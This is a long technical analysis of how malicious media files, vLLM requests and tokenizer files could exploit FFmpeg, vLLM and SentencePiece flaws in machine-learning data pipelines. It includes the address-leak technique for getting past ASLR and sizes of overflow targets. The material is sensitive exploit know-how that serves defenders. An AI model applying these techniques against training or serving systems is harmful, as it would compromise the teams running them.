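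The best-known flaw was in the H.264 decoder. H.264 divides a frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to, because it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block in the same slice. The table holds 16-bit numbers, and the largest, 65,535, means "no slice". But the counter that numbers the slices is 32 bits wide and has no cap. If a frame has enough slices for one to be numbered 65,535, the decoder treats an empty position outside the picture as a real neighbour and writes out of bounds.

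Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame. The confusion dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a security flaw. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the flaw. Fuzzing had similarly missed the libwebp overflow. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit because it writes only a few bytes. Still, restricting codecs would not have kept the file out, because almost any allow-list for web video includes H.264.

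depthfirst, a security start-up, had no access to Mythos and used models it could already get. Its agent maps where outside data enters the program, follows the data through the code and builds an input that triggers the suspected flaw. It found 21 flaws for about $1,000, some of them 15 to 20 years old.

AISLE, another security company, uses a mixture of models, including small ones. On August 5, 2026 it announced 21 issues, of which six had CVE numbers. On August 27 AISLE added seven more CVEs, including an error from 2007. (Cohere, which develops language models, bought the company in November.)

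All four companies sell AI, and depthfirst and AISLE used the search to demonstrate their products, so their cost comparisons deserve some suspicion. depthfirst compares its $1,000 with Anthropic's $10,000, but Anthropic has not said how many flaws it found for that amount, and nobody has compared how serious the two sets of flaws are. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* makes the gap look far larger by treating the $10,000 as the price of a single run.

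A CVE number alone does not confirm that a machine-found flaw is real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one GitHub repository, all of which reached the US government's database. A published fix is much better evidence. Anthropic includes the fix in its detailed reports, and outside security firms checked those findings before FFmpeg received them. Debian records fixes for all 13 of AISLE's CVEs. Daily Security Review writes that FFmpeg has patched all 21 flaws depthfirst found, but Debian's list contains none of the nine CVE numbers assigned to them, so a team that follows only that list would miss those flaws.

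### Which flaws a dataset file can reach

A training job mostly opens stored files, which can reach FFmpeg's decoders and container parsers. They normally can't reach the code that handles live network streams or writes new files, unless the job itself uses it.

The table sorts 27 flaws on this basis. The components for depthfirst's nine numbered flaws come from a list by HEAL Security. Anthropic's row covers the H.264 flaw and four others, in one video decoder and three audio decoders. The table omits Google's 13 flaws because no public breakdown covers them all.

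| Search | Stored file | Network stream | Writing, sending or command line | Depends on the job, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, five flaws | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| depthfirst, nine numbered flaws | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| AISLE, first six CVEs | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AISLE, next seven CVEs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

So a stored file can reach at least 11 of the 27 flaws, though it can reach two of those only if the job decodes on a GPU. The two flaws from depthfirst are in the VP9 decoder and the parser for MPEG transport streams, a container from digital television. VP9 is a common web codec, and its flaw was only a year old, dating from March 2025.

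Two of the five uncertain cases matter to training. One is an integer overflow in swscale, the part of FFmpeg that resizes pictures and converts their colours. Most loaders ask for RGB frames, so they are likely to run swscale on whatever the decoder produces. The other is in the code that writes the header for HEVC video in an MP4 file. A job that cuts clips by copying the compressed stream into a new MP4 passes untrusted data to this code. Nobody has published a test of either flaw on a training pipeline.

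depthfirst's most serious finding falls outside the table because it has no CVE number. It is a heap overflow in the code that receives AV1 video over RTP, a protocol for live streams, and depthfirst used it to redirect the program's execution with one small packet. Daily Security Review includes video-upload services among the exposed systems. VPNCentral's *21 FFmpeg zero-days expose media systems to remote code execution risk* explains that FFmpeg has to be processing a live stream that the attacker controls, which an uploaded or downloaded clip wouldn't normally cause. A job that hands web addresses from a dataset directly to FFmpeg, instead of downloading the files first, is a possible exception.

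depthfirst's other unnumbered findings include flaws in the parsers for AVI and for CAF, Apple's audio container, which stored files can reach.

Anthropic found a heap overflow in the decoder for Dirac, a rare video codec that the BBC developed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* (2026) describes an 83-byte stream that makes the decoder write zeros beyond its buffer. The attacker can't write any other values there, which gives much less control than JFrog had with MagicYUV. Claude rated the flaw critical, and the outside firm Calif lowered the rating to high.

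### Three audio decoders

Audio decoders have the same flaws as video decoders, although audio formats look simpler. A decoder calculates how many samples a packet contains, reserves memory for them and then fills it. Anthropic's three audio findings all come from numbers the decoder didn't check before it started.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6* (2026) describes an integer overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for FastAudio, a codec used in games. Each FastAudio block takes 40 bytes per channel and expands to 256 samples. FFmpeg divided the packet's size by 40 to get the number of blocks, then multiplied by 256 in 32-bit arithmetic to get the number of samples. With 16,777,217 blocks, the true product is 4,294,967,552, which wraps round to 256. The decoder would then reserve memory for one block but write nearly 17 million.

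That takes a single packet of about 671 megabytes. If a packet that large caused the crash, a service that limits audio files to 100 megabytes, as Google Cloud does, would have rejected the file, but a scraper that keeps recordings of any size might have accepted it. The fix also rejects packets too short to hold one block, and Anthropic doesn't say which of the two cases its test file used.

On2 AVC is an audio codec from On2, the company whose video codecs preceded VP9. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* (2026), the decoder could also write past a buffer, and the fix again limits the number of blocks before multiplying. Debian lists a 2014 flaw in the same decoder that also came from a missing limit on a number.

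The third flaw, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7* (2026), is an out-of-bounds read in the decoder for PSXC, a PlayStation variant of ADPCM. ADPCM is a family of simple codecs that store the differences between samples. Each file specifies how many bytes a block has and how many channels share it. The decoder didn't check that the bytes divided evenly among the channels, and could read past the end of the data if they didn't. The fix rejects files whose blocks don't divide evenly.

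Anthropic triggered these crashes with test programs that pass data straight to one decoder. A real file must first pass through a container parser, which might reject the unusual values. For FastAudio, Anthropic writes that an attacker could wrap the data in a container that selects this decoder, but none of the three reports describes a complete media file that does so, or any code execution. It is reasonable to infer that a dataset file could reach the decoders, but what an attacker could gain beyond a crash is unknown.

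AISLE found a fourth audio flaw, an out-of-bounds access in the decoder for ADX, another codec used in games. Debian lists versions 4.4 to 8.1.2 as affected.

### The new audio decoder in Hugging Face Datasets

Before version 4.0, Hugging Face Datasets decoded audio with soundfile, a Python package built around the C library libsndfile. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, replaced soundfile with TorchCodec, so Datasets now decodes every audio column with FFmpeg. Older code that reads `audio["array"]` still works, so a team could upgrade Datasets and start running FFmpeg on strangers' recordings without changing its own code.

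libsndfile was no safe haven. In 2021 its developers fixed a heap overflow, numbered CVE-2021-3246, in its decoder for Microsoft's version of ADPCM, and a crafted WAV file was enough to trigger it. The change swapped one C library for another. But libsndfile reads a couple of dozen formats, and FFmpeg reads hundreds. libsndfile has no decoder for On2 AVC, FastAudio, PSXC or ADX, so before version 4.0 a file in an audio column could not have reached any of those four flaws.

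The switch also affects how fixes arrive. soundfile's wheels contain their own copy of libsndfile, whereas TorchCodec uses the FFmpeg installed on the machine, so system updates can fix it. That helps only once the operating system's distributor has released a fix. In late November 2026, Debian still listed its current and previous stable releases as vulnerable to the ADX flaw and had postponed the update.

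TorchCodec has a separate decoder for WAV files, most of which hold uncompressed samples and take very little code to read. A team whose speech dataset is entirely WAV could use this decoder to avoid most of FFmpeg. Datasets 4.0 creates TorchCodec's general audio decoder, however, so the team would have to turn off automatic decoding and call the WAV decoder itself. Checking that a file's name ends in `.wav` isn't a substitute, because FFmpeg identifies a file's format from its contents, and even a genuine WAV file can hold compressed audio.

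The same release of Datasets, version 4.0, removed support for loading scripts, which were a much easier way to attack users. These scripts were Python programs supplied by a dataset's author, and earlier versions could run them if the user allowed it. For users who had allowed them, upgrading almost certainly reduced the overall risk, even with FFmpeg's extra decoders.

### Decoding on a GPU

NVIDIA's graphics cards contain a circuit called NVDEC that decodes video, and Vulkan is an interface through which programs can use such circuits on cards from several makers. Hardware decoding only partly keeps an attacker's bytes out of C code, because FFmpeg still parses the container on the CPU, reads the headers of the compressed stream, allocates memory and sends instructions to the card.

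Two of AISLE's findings are in that remaining code. In the NVDEC flaw, a crafted video uses up the picture buffers available for decoding. FFmpeg's error handling then frees a piece of memory, and the calling function frees it again. This double free can corrupt the records of which memory is in use. In the Vulkan flaw, an HEVC video overflows an array on the stack, which also holds the addresses that functions return to. AISLE presents both flaws as possible routes to code execution and scores them 8.7 out of 10, but describes no working exploit for either.

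Hardware decoding is fairly new code. The Vulkan flaw, for example, exists only in versions 8.0 to 8.1.2. Debian has since listed another integer overflow in FFmpeg's Vulkan decoding, which was still present in 9.0.2.

GPU decoding avoids some flaws. The H.264 error, for example, is in the software that reconstructs the blocks of a picture, and NVDEC does that step in hardware. But GPUs support only a few codecs, and programs typically fall back on FFmpeg's software decoders for the rest. An attacker's file would then still reach a C decoder if it used a rare codec.

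In 2025 NVIDIA fixed out-of-bounds writes in nvJPEG2000, its library for decoding JPEG 2000 images on a GPU. A crafted image could trigger them.

### Rust around FFmpeg

Runway, a company that trains video-generating models, wrote its own decoder after an existing one had silently put sound and picture out of sync in its training data. *AVTensor* (Heijdens, 2026) describes the new decoder, a Rust library that Runway uses for both preprocessing and training. Rust catches many memory errors at compile time, but AVTensor calls FFmpeg's C functions, and Heijdens writes that "the hot loops run inside FFmpeg either way". A malicious FastAudio or MagicYUV stream would still reach the same faulty C code.

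Rust can protect only the code around those calls. In AVTensor, that code estimates the size of the output from the file's timestamps and metadata, reserves all the memory at once and then writes each frame into place. Heijdens acknowledges that the estimate can be wrong for malformed files. In ordinary Rust code, a wrong estimate would normally cause an error instead of an overflow. But calling C requires Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which switches off some of these protections. Carlini and colleagues report an out-of-bounds write in an unsafe section of a virtual-machine program written in a memory-safe language.

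Other choices in AVTensor favour speed over isolation. It decodes in threads that share one process, so a crash in FFmpeg would crash the whole loader. It also reads videos directly from cloud storage during decoding, so the process running FFmpeg needs access to the bucket if it is private. Runway had good reason to do this, since it cut the time to load 100 batches from 176 seconds to 122. A separate decoding process without storage credentials would be safer, but would probably lose some of the time saved.

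Removing the risk requires replacing the decoder as well as the wrapper. Symphonia, an audio library written in Rust, replaces the decoders for common music and speech formats, but no comparable library covers the range of video formats that FFmpeg reads.

### The developers' complaint

FFmpeg's developers have publicly objected to some of this work. In October 2025 they ridiculed a Big Sleep report about a flaw in the LucasArts codec that affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game, *Rebel Assault II*. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes their argument that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to find faults in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to fix them. It also quotes them as saying that FFmpeg "aims to play every video file ever made", which is why the decoder exists.

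The developers' argument about the risk is weak, because whoever makes a malicious file also chooses its codec, however few people own the game. The CineForm flaw is also in a codec that most people never use, yet JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1192* (2026) warns that an attacker could use it to replace the address of a clean-up function and execute code, much as JFrog did with MagicYUV. A flaw in a rare codec may be serious for a job that opens a million files from strangers, even if it is trivial to someone watching films at home.

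They have a stronger case about the work involved. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a file transfer program about as widely used as FFmpeg, and closed its reward scheme for security reports in February 2026 after receiving many invented ones. By the autumn the reports had become good, but Stenberg (2026) said in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each one takes hours or days to assess. He added that they rarely contain fixes, although the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports from an Anthropic scanner in one email. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), found no false positives among them, but runs the project alone, as a hobby, under a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

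FFmpeg's response to Anthropic supports the view that the quarrel is mostly about who does this work. Anthropic sent patches with its first findings, and the developers thanked it publicly. For the Dirac flaw and the three audio flaws, Anthropic and the outside firms took 45 to 63 days to check the findings and pass them on, and FFmpeg then had patches ready in 7 to 19 days.

The number of reports has kept growing. In late November 2026, Debian listed 178 FFmpeg flaws from the most recent batches of CVE numbers as still open in at least one of its releases. Debian doesn't record who found them or whether AI was involved, and many are memory leaks or crashes rather than overflows. When depthfirst published its results, The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* warned that finding flaws had become cheap but fixing them had not. A training team on a stable Debian release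 can now wait months for a patch to a published flaw, while anyone can read about its cause and fix.

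## The 2026 vLLM video exploit and whether it carries over to training jobs

JFrog's MagicYUV exploit relied on fixed addresses, so it failed wherever ASLR was on. Four months earlier, vLLM's developers had published an advisory about an attack that bypassed ASLR by first making the server leak an address.

vLLM is an open-source program that runs large language models and answers requests over a network. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* counts more than three million downloads a month. Most users serve chatbots or other text models with it. Data teams also run it on their own machines to caption pictures and clips, or to score them for filtering, because it handles many requests at once. The attack, numbered CVE-2026-22778, combines a leak in vLLM with an overflow in the copy of FFmpeg that came with it.

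### An address in an error message

When Pillow can't identify an image, it raises an error that includes Python's standard description of the object holding the image's bytes, which gives the object's memory address. vLLM returned the whole message to the sender, so anyone could learn an address in the server's heap by sending a broken image.

A leaked heap address can help an attacker locate code, even though it points to data, because ASLR shifts large regions of memory by a random amount and regions near each other tend to move together. The advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) estimates that the leaked address reduced the possible positions of the system's C library from about four billion to about eight, or from 32 unknown bits to three.

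If a wrong guess crashed the server and it restarted with a new layout, the attacker could send another broken picture, get a new address and try again. With a one-in-eight chance each time, the attacker would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding within eight attempts and a 93% chance within 20.

### The JPEG 2000 overflow

JPEG 2000 is an image format used in digital cinema and archives. A video can consist entirely of JPEG 2000 frames, and FFmpeg has a decoder for them.

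Like MagicYUV, JPEG 2000 can store brightness at full size and each colour plane at half the width and height. The file contains a list that assigns each plane its role, and FFmpeg followed this list without checking that each plane fitted the buffer for that role. In a frame of 200 by 100 pixels, the brightness plane takes 20,000 bytes and each colour plane takes 5,000, so if the list assigns the brightness plane to a colour buffer, the decoder writes 15,000 bytes past the end. That overflow is three quarters of the brightness plane, compared with one extra row in the MagicYUV file, and the attacker can change its size by choosing the frame's dimensions. The advisory describes overwriting the address of a function that frees a buffer, the same kind of target as JFrog's.

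Google had published the overflow on September 9, 2025, almost five months before the vLLM advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. vLLM used OpenCV to read video, and OpenCV's wheels contained FFmpeg 5.1, so people who installed vLLM also installed the vulnerable decoder. A team that checked only the packages it had chosen would have seen vLLM, and perhaps OpenCV, but not FFmpeg.

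The advisory confusingly attributes the flaw in places to OpenJPEG, a separate JPEG 2000 library. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* links the attack to the flaw Google published, and that record names FFmpeg's own decoder, so updating OpenJPEG probably would not have helped. OpenCV uses OpenJPEG for still pictures, so a JPEG 2000 photograph that img2dataset downloads would not reach the faulty FFmpeg code. The attacker needs a program that opens the file as a video.

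### Versions and conditions

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected. The range probably starts there because vLLM replaced the video library decord with OpenCV, a change recorded in *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*, a ticket from Red Hat's AI platform team.

The attack works only if the server runs a model that accepts video. The attacker sends a request containing a video's web address, and vLLM downloads and decodes the video. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default installation requires no login, and turning on an API key doesn't stop the attack because one route processes the video before it checks the key. Red Hat scores the flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and offers no workaround. OX Security suggests turning off video models until the server runs vLLM 0.14.1.

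The advisory says the two flaws together let an attacker run commands on the server, but it gives no success rate and doesn't describe the test machine. It is still stronger evidence than JFrog's, because the attack targets a machine-learning program and includes a way around ASLR.

### What the update left behind

Version 0.14.1 removes memory addresses from error messages and requires a newer OpenCV. Later reports cast doubt on both changes.

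Aizen (2026), in *PYSEC-2026-3408*, found that vLLM still leaked addresses. Its developers had added the cleaning step on January 9 at four places in the part of vLLM that imitates OpenAI's programming interface. Six days later they added a similar part that imitates Anthropic's interface and returned error messages uncleaned. By late May, five places in the code did this, two of them in a speech-to-text service. A broken picture sent to the Anthropic-style interface revealed the same kind of address as before. The database entry gives 0.23.0 as the last affected version. (It also lists every version back to 0.0.1, which conflicts with Aizen's account that the interface dates from January 2026.)

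The overflow may also have survived in the newer OpenCV, which OX Security describes as a fixed release. An issue on GitHub lists the contents of an opencv-python 4.13.0.92 wheel, which still include FFmpeg 5.1. OpenCV's build instructions had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since January 6, and the issue suggests that the build system reused an old image. Scanners found 14 known FFmpeg flaws in the wheels. In February 2026, the last FFmpeg 5.1 release listed on Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* page was 5.1.7, which was still vulnerable to the JPEG 2000 overflow. In June, OpenCV's *Releases* page listed nothing newer than 4.13.0.92.

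If both reports are right, a vLLM server updated in the spring could still have had both flaws used in the attack. The version number doesn't prove the overflow was there, because OpenCV's developers could have added the fix to the older FFmpeg, and the issue doesn't mention testing the new wheel with a malicious video. A team can check which FFmpeg its wheel contains by listing the wheel's files.

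Some users couldn't install the newer OpenCV. It contains an old encryption library that fails a self-test on computers set up to meet FIPS, a US government standard for cryptography, and the program then crashes at startup. In April, rdwj (2026) proposed in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that vLLM install OpenCV only for people who ask for video support, since most users run text models. A maintainer replied that vLLM still needed it for video, and the proposal was still open in late May. The project had briefly made PyAV its standard video library, then made it optional because of PyAV's licence. These changes explain why JFrog's MagicYUV test crashed vLLM through PyAV while the February attack went through OpenCV.

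A program that uses OpenCV only for still pictures doesn't need FFmpeg. *feat*, a code change to the document text extractor Unstructured, replaces the standard OpenCV wheels with a build without FFmpeg, which removes all 14 flaws. The same build should also work for an image crawler such as img2dataset.

### A dataset file gets no reply

Someone attacking a vLLM server can send as many requests as they like and read each reply. An attacker who publishes a malicious dataset file must wait, perhaps for months, until a training job opens it. The file can't contain the training process's memory addresses, because that process didn't exist when the file was made, and the attacker doesn't receive any error messages.

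Without a leak, each attempt has about a one in four billion chance of success, by the advisory's estimate. Even if an attacker planted 41,000 videos (the number of LAION-400M images that expired domains put within reach), and each got its own guess in a separate process, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about one in 105,000. Nearly all the failed attempts would cause a crash, and a team would probably investigate long before one succeeded.

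An attacker can get each function's exact offset within its library from a public container image, but ASLR shifts each library as a whole by a random amount, so the attacker still doesn't know where any library starts.

The attacker also has less control over what lies next to the overflowing buffer. On a server, the attacker can arrange memory by sending harmless requests beforehand. In a training job, the contents of memory depend partly on which clips the worker decoded earlier, and most jobs shuffle their data. But the attacker can still do some of the arranging within a single file, as the iPhone WebP attack did with metadata, and a video with thousands of frames gives plenty of room for this.

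These obstacles make blind code execution unlikely but don't rule it out. In 2021 Google's Project Zero described FORCEDENTRY, another NSO Group exploit for iPhones, which used an overflow in the image format JBIG2. The file combined the format's drawing operations into a small working computer that could calculate the memory addresses the exploit needed while the phone decoded the file, so the attacker needed no reply from the phone. This technique depended on unusual features of JBIG2, and the advisory describes nothing similar for JPEG 2000.

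An overflow can also do harm when the attacker doesn't know any memory addresses. If it only changes data near the buffer, such as another clip's pixels, the attacker only needs to know how far that data is from the buffer. ASLR doesn't change that distance when the buffer and the data are in the same region of the heap.

A fine-tuning service is more like the vLLM server than an ordinary training job. A customer can upload one file after another, and the service usually explains why it rejected a file. If the explanation includes Pillow's error message, it leaks a memory address, just as vLLM did. The address helps an attacker only if the same process, or one with the same memory layout, decodes their next file. Services can avoid this leak by writing their own error messages.

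A person who hosts linked files also gets a little feedback, because the web server's log shows when a job fetches a file and whether it fetches it again later. A second request might mean that the first attempt crashed the job, but it doesn't reveal a memory address.

### How PyTorch starts its workers

How PyTorch creates its data-loading workers determines whether each one gets its own address layout. PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025) describes three methods, all from Python's standard library.

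With `fork`, the operating system copies the training process, and Python's *multiprocessing* documentation describes the copy as "effectively identical to the parent process". With `forkserver`, Python first starts a separate server process, then copies that for each worker. With `spawn`, it starts a new Python interpreter for each worker. The documentation doesn't cover ASLR, but on Linux a copied process keeps the memory layout of the original, while a newly started program gets a new one.

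| Method | Default for | Workers' address layout on Linux | What a worker's memory starts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fork` | Linux with Python 3.13 or older | Same as the training process | A copy of the training process |
| `forkserver` | Linux with Python 3.14 or newer | Same as each other, but different from the training process | A copy of the server process |
| `spawn` | Windows and macOS | Different for each worker | A new Python interpreter |

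With either of the Linux defaults, all the workers of one training process share a memory layout. PyTorch normally creates new workers for each pass through the data, but these are copies of the same original process and keep its layout. An address leaked from one worker in the first pass would still be valid in another worker weeks later. A large job usually starts a separate training process for each GPU, so a run on 512 GPUs would have 512 layouts.

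Attackers have exploited a shared memory layout on web servers that replace crashed workers with new copies. They guess an address a piece at a time and watch which guesses cause a crash. The method depends on seeing the result of each guess, which a dataset's author normally can't do. Without those results, a shared layout would only let an attacker avoid repeating wrong guesses, which reduces the average number of guesses needed from about four billion to about two billion.

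With `fork`, each worker also starts with a copy of everything the training process had loaded into memory, which may include access keys. An out-of-bounds read could then leak part of a key, and code running in the worker could search for it. The other two methods, `spawn` and `forkserver`, avoid copying that memory, but the workers still inherit environment variables, where many teams keep their credentials. A team can select `spawn` through a setting in PyTorch's data loader, though workers then start more slowly.

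Some jobs run without data-loading workers, which is PyTorch's default, so the training process decodes the files itself. An attacker who gained code execution there would be inside the process that holds the model.

### What happens when a worker crashes

When a worker hits a segmentation fault (an access to memory that its process doesn't own), a PyTorch handler prints a message before the worker dies. In Debian's copy of PyTorch's *DataLoader.cpp*, the message reports an unexpected segmentation fault but doesn't include the name of the file that the worker was decoding. The training process then checks its workers and raises an error. According to a comment in PyTorch's code, the training process would otherwise wait forever for data from the dead worker.

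When the scheduler restarts the failed program, Linux chooses a new memory layout, so anything the attacker learned about the old one is useless. Repeated guessing therefore works less well against PyTorch than against a web server that quietly replaces its workers.

A training script can accidentally undo this protection if an engineer, to avoid losing runs to broken videos, changes it to catch the error, create new workers and continue. Under `fork` or `forkserver`, the new workers have the same memory layout as the old ones, so each malicious clip gives the attacker another guess at it. Without a leaked address, the attacker still needs a great many guesses. But if an address has leaked, the script allows repeated attempts, as a server would. It is safer to restart the whole program and skip the bad file.

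The file that caused the crash can be hard to find without a log of file names. Each worker prepares two batches in advance by default, so with ten workers the loader may be up to 20 batches ahead of the model. The last batch in the training log is therefore probably not the one that caused the crash.

### Captioning scraped video

Teams that train video models usually have a vision-language model write a text description of each clip. If they run that model in vLLM and let vLLM open the clips, scraped videos reach the decoder that the February attack exploited. The team's own script delivers the file, so the attacker doesn't need access to the server, and a firewall or login requirement doesn't prevent the overflow.

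vLLM returns the error message containing the leak to the captioning script, which may log it, but the video's author never sees it. The author can probably crash the server, as JFrog did with MagicYUV, but has to get past ASLR without the leak, as with a training job. This conclusion is an inference from how vLLM works. The advisory covers attacks through the network interface and includes no test of captioning.

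A captioning server is likely to stay up longer than a training worker and to decode more files from strangers, since many teams caption clips before deciding which to keep. It may also have permission to write captions to the dataset. If it accepts outside requests, an attacker can request a memory address directly and then has both parts of the original attack. Some teams share one vLLM server between data processing and a public demo to save GPUs, which would expose the server in this way.

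Error messages can reach people outside the team in less obvious ways. If a script saves an error message in place of a caption, the team might later publish it with the dataset. By then the server has almost certainly restarted, so the memory address in the message is useless. A public status page that shows errors as they happen would be more dangerous, because the address could still be valid.

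The script can keep videos away from vLLM's decoder by decoding the frames itself and passing only pixels. The attacker's bytes then reach the script's decoder, which may be another copy of FFmpeg. This is an improvement if the script runs in an isolated process with no credentials and allows only the common web codecs. That codec restriction would have excluded JPEG 2000. Because the script passes only pixels, the GPU machine would not have to decode any video.

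### Evidence of real attacks

There is little public evidence about attacks on vLLM servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes an assessment from February 3, 2026 that marks exploitation as "none" and the attack as one that criminals could automate. The assessment came a day after the advisory, so it doesn't cover what happened after the details had circulated. A CVE record also lists affected software rather than victims, so it would not show whether anyone had used a decoder flaw against a particular training job.

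The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved HDF5, not a media format, so it doesn't show whether anyone has attacked a training job through a media decoder.

Failed attacks on training jobs would be hard to recognise because video decoders often crash without anyone attacking them. In the PyTorch Forums thread *RuntimeError*, a user with 1.6 million videos describes workers crashing with segmentation faults before the program finished one pass through the data. The same code ran without trouble on a larger machine, and the crashes came sooner with more workers, which suggests a fault in the first machine or its software. Another user reported something similar. Neither mentioned malicious files, but the error would have looked the same if one had caused it.

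## The SentencePiece model-file flaw and other tokenizer bugs

Language models train on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits their text into numbered pieces. Plain text has no header or frame sizes for an attacker to falsify, but the tokenizer loads its vocabulary from a file, which usually comes from whoever published the base model. In 2025 and 2026, public databases recorded flaws in both the code that loads these files and the code that splits text.

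SentencePiece's documentation gives the example sentence "I saw a girl with a telescope." With a vocabulary of 1,000 pieces, the library splits it into 14. The word "girl" is a single piece, number 939, but "telescope" isn't in the vocabulary, so the library splits it into `te`, `le`, `s`, `c`, `o` and `pe`.

### The tokenizer file and the text

A fine-tuning job gives its tokenizer two kinds of untrusted input, usually from different people.

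| Input | Who writes it | When the tokenizer reads it | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece `.model` file | The base model's publisher | Once, at loading | CVE-2026-1260 |
| `tokenizer.json` file | The base model's publisher | Once, at loading | CVE-2026-85670 |
| Text | The dataset's authors | Throughout tokenization | CVE-2025-52566 |

Filtering the dataset does not protect against a malicious tokenizer file. A team that downloads models only from a trusted publisher still has to tokenize text from untrusted sources.

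Teams that train a model from scratch often create their own tokenizer from their corpus. Google describes a harmful file in the CVE record, MITRE's *Invalid Memory Access in Sentencepiece* (2026), as one "not created in the normal training procedure". Someone who only contributes text to the corpus therefore shouldn't be able to trigger CVE-2026-1260, which requires a hand-edited tokenizer file.

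A SentencePiece model file is easy to edit. *sentencepiece 0.2.3* (Kudo, 2026) shows how to add a piece to an existing file in a few lines of Python, but warns that the project doesn't officially support doing so. People who adapt models make such edits for ordinary reasons, such as adding a marker for the start of a user's turn, so an edited file isn't suspicious in itself.

### What a .model file contains

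A `.model` file is stored in Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for structured data. Unlike a pickle file, it contains no instructions for a loader to follow. A team that has switched to safetensors to avoid pickle may still load a `.model` file from the same download.

Most of the file is a list of pieces, each with a score and a type. A piece's position in the list is its numeric ID. SentencePiece uses the scores to choose between ways of splitting a word. In its unigram method, each score is the logarithm of a piece's probability, and the library picks the split with the highest total. The type marks special pieces, such as user-defined symbols that the tokenizer must not split.

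The file also contains normalization rules, which SentencePiece applies before it splits the text. One rule in SentencePiece's documentation joins the letter A and two accents into the single character Ầ, so both ways of typing it produce the same pieces. The tokenizer's author can add other rules. For example, a rule that replaces `foo` with `bar` turns `foobar` into `barbar`. If several rules match at the same place, SentencePiece applies the one with the longest match.

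Comparing every rule with every position in a text would be slow, so SentencePiece compiles the rules into a trie, a branching structure that a program follows one byte at a time. The `.model` file stores the trie as an array of four-byte units, followed by the replacement texts. Each unit contains an offset, which the search combines with the next byte of text to get the position of the next unit.

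Anyone who edits the model file can choose the offsets in its trie array. In an array of 1,000 units, an offset could lead to position 50,000. Darts-clone, the C++ library that SentencePiece uses for tries, doesn't catch this because the array's size "is not used in search methods", according to a comment in its source code. The search reads whatever is in memory at that position. Any check has to happen in SentencePiece, before the first search.

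### Which flaw did version 0.2.1 fix?

Public descriptions of CVE-2026-1260 agree that SentencePiece 0.2.1 fixed it, but they give two different causes.

SentencePiece's release notes attribute the heap overflow to "an invalid precompiled normalization model", meaning the compiled normalization rules. Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting sentencepiece package* (2026) gives the same cause in almost the same words, so it probably repeats the release notes and isn't separate evidence.

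The other explanation concerns a class called PrefixMatcher. While normalizing text, SentencePiece must detect where a user-defined symbol begins so that it can leave the symbol unchanged. PrefixMatcher does this with its own trie, which it builds from the symbols when SentencePiece loads the file.

In C, a string traditionally ends with a zero byte, and a function finds the end by reading until it reaches one. Newer C++ code often passes a view, which is an address and a length and needs no zero byte. For example, a view of "cat" can point to the first three letters of "category". A function that ignores the length and looks for a zero byte will read all of "category" and continue past it if no zero follows.

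PrefixMatcher received string views but passed only their addresses to Darts-clone's trie-building function. That function accepts a list of lengths, but without one it assumes that every string ends in a zero byte, so it would read past the end of any string that didn't.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) links the CVE to a specific code change. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) reproduces the changed line, which now passes the lengths, and the change's title, "Fix memory leak and invalid memory access in PrefixMatcher". The official CVE title also refers to "invalid memory access". The code therefore supports the PrefixMatcher explanation. *sentencepiece is vulnerable to Heap-based Buffer Overflow* (2025), from the security company Aikido, gave the same explanation five months before the CVE.

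It is less clear how a malicious file would trigger this bug. According to CVE Reports, the attacker needs a file whose entries don't end in a zero byte, but this is true of every `.model` file, because Protocol Buffers store a string's length and no terminator. C++'s standard string type adds a zero byte when a program loads the text, so if SentencePiece gave PrefixMatcher views of whole standard strings, the missing lengths would normally have done no harm.

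The release notes could therefore describe a separate fix for the compiled rules, which is plausible because Darts-clone's searches are unchecked. Or the developers may have described the PrefixMatcher fix loosely, since both tries belong to SentencePiece's normalizer. Either way, version 0.2.1 should fix the problem.

There is little evidence of what an attacker could gain. The changed line explains an out-of-bounds read, but not how it would lead to a write. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) lists a crash, leaked information and "potentially" code execution as possible results. CVE Reports lists the exploit as a proof of concept but describes the attack only in theory, and parts of its account are unreliable. For example, it claims that PyTorch bundles SentencePiece, but the standard PyTorch package doesn't. CISA marked exploitation as "none" when Google published the CVE.

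### Five months without a CVE number

The developers released version 0.2.1 in August 2025. Release Alert's *google/sentencepiece* dates what must be this release to August 12, and Aikido published its warning six days later. Google reserved a CVE number on January 20, 2026, and published the record two days later. In the five months between the release and the CVE record, anyone could learn from the release notes that older versions had a heap overflow, but a scanner that searched for CVE numbers would have missed it.

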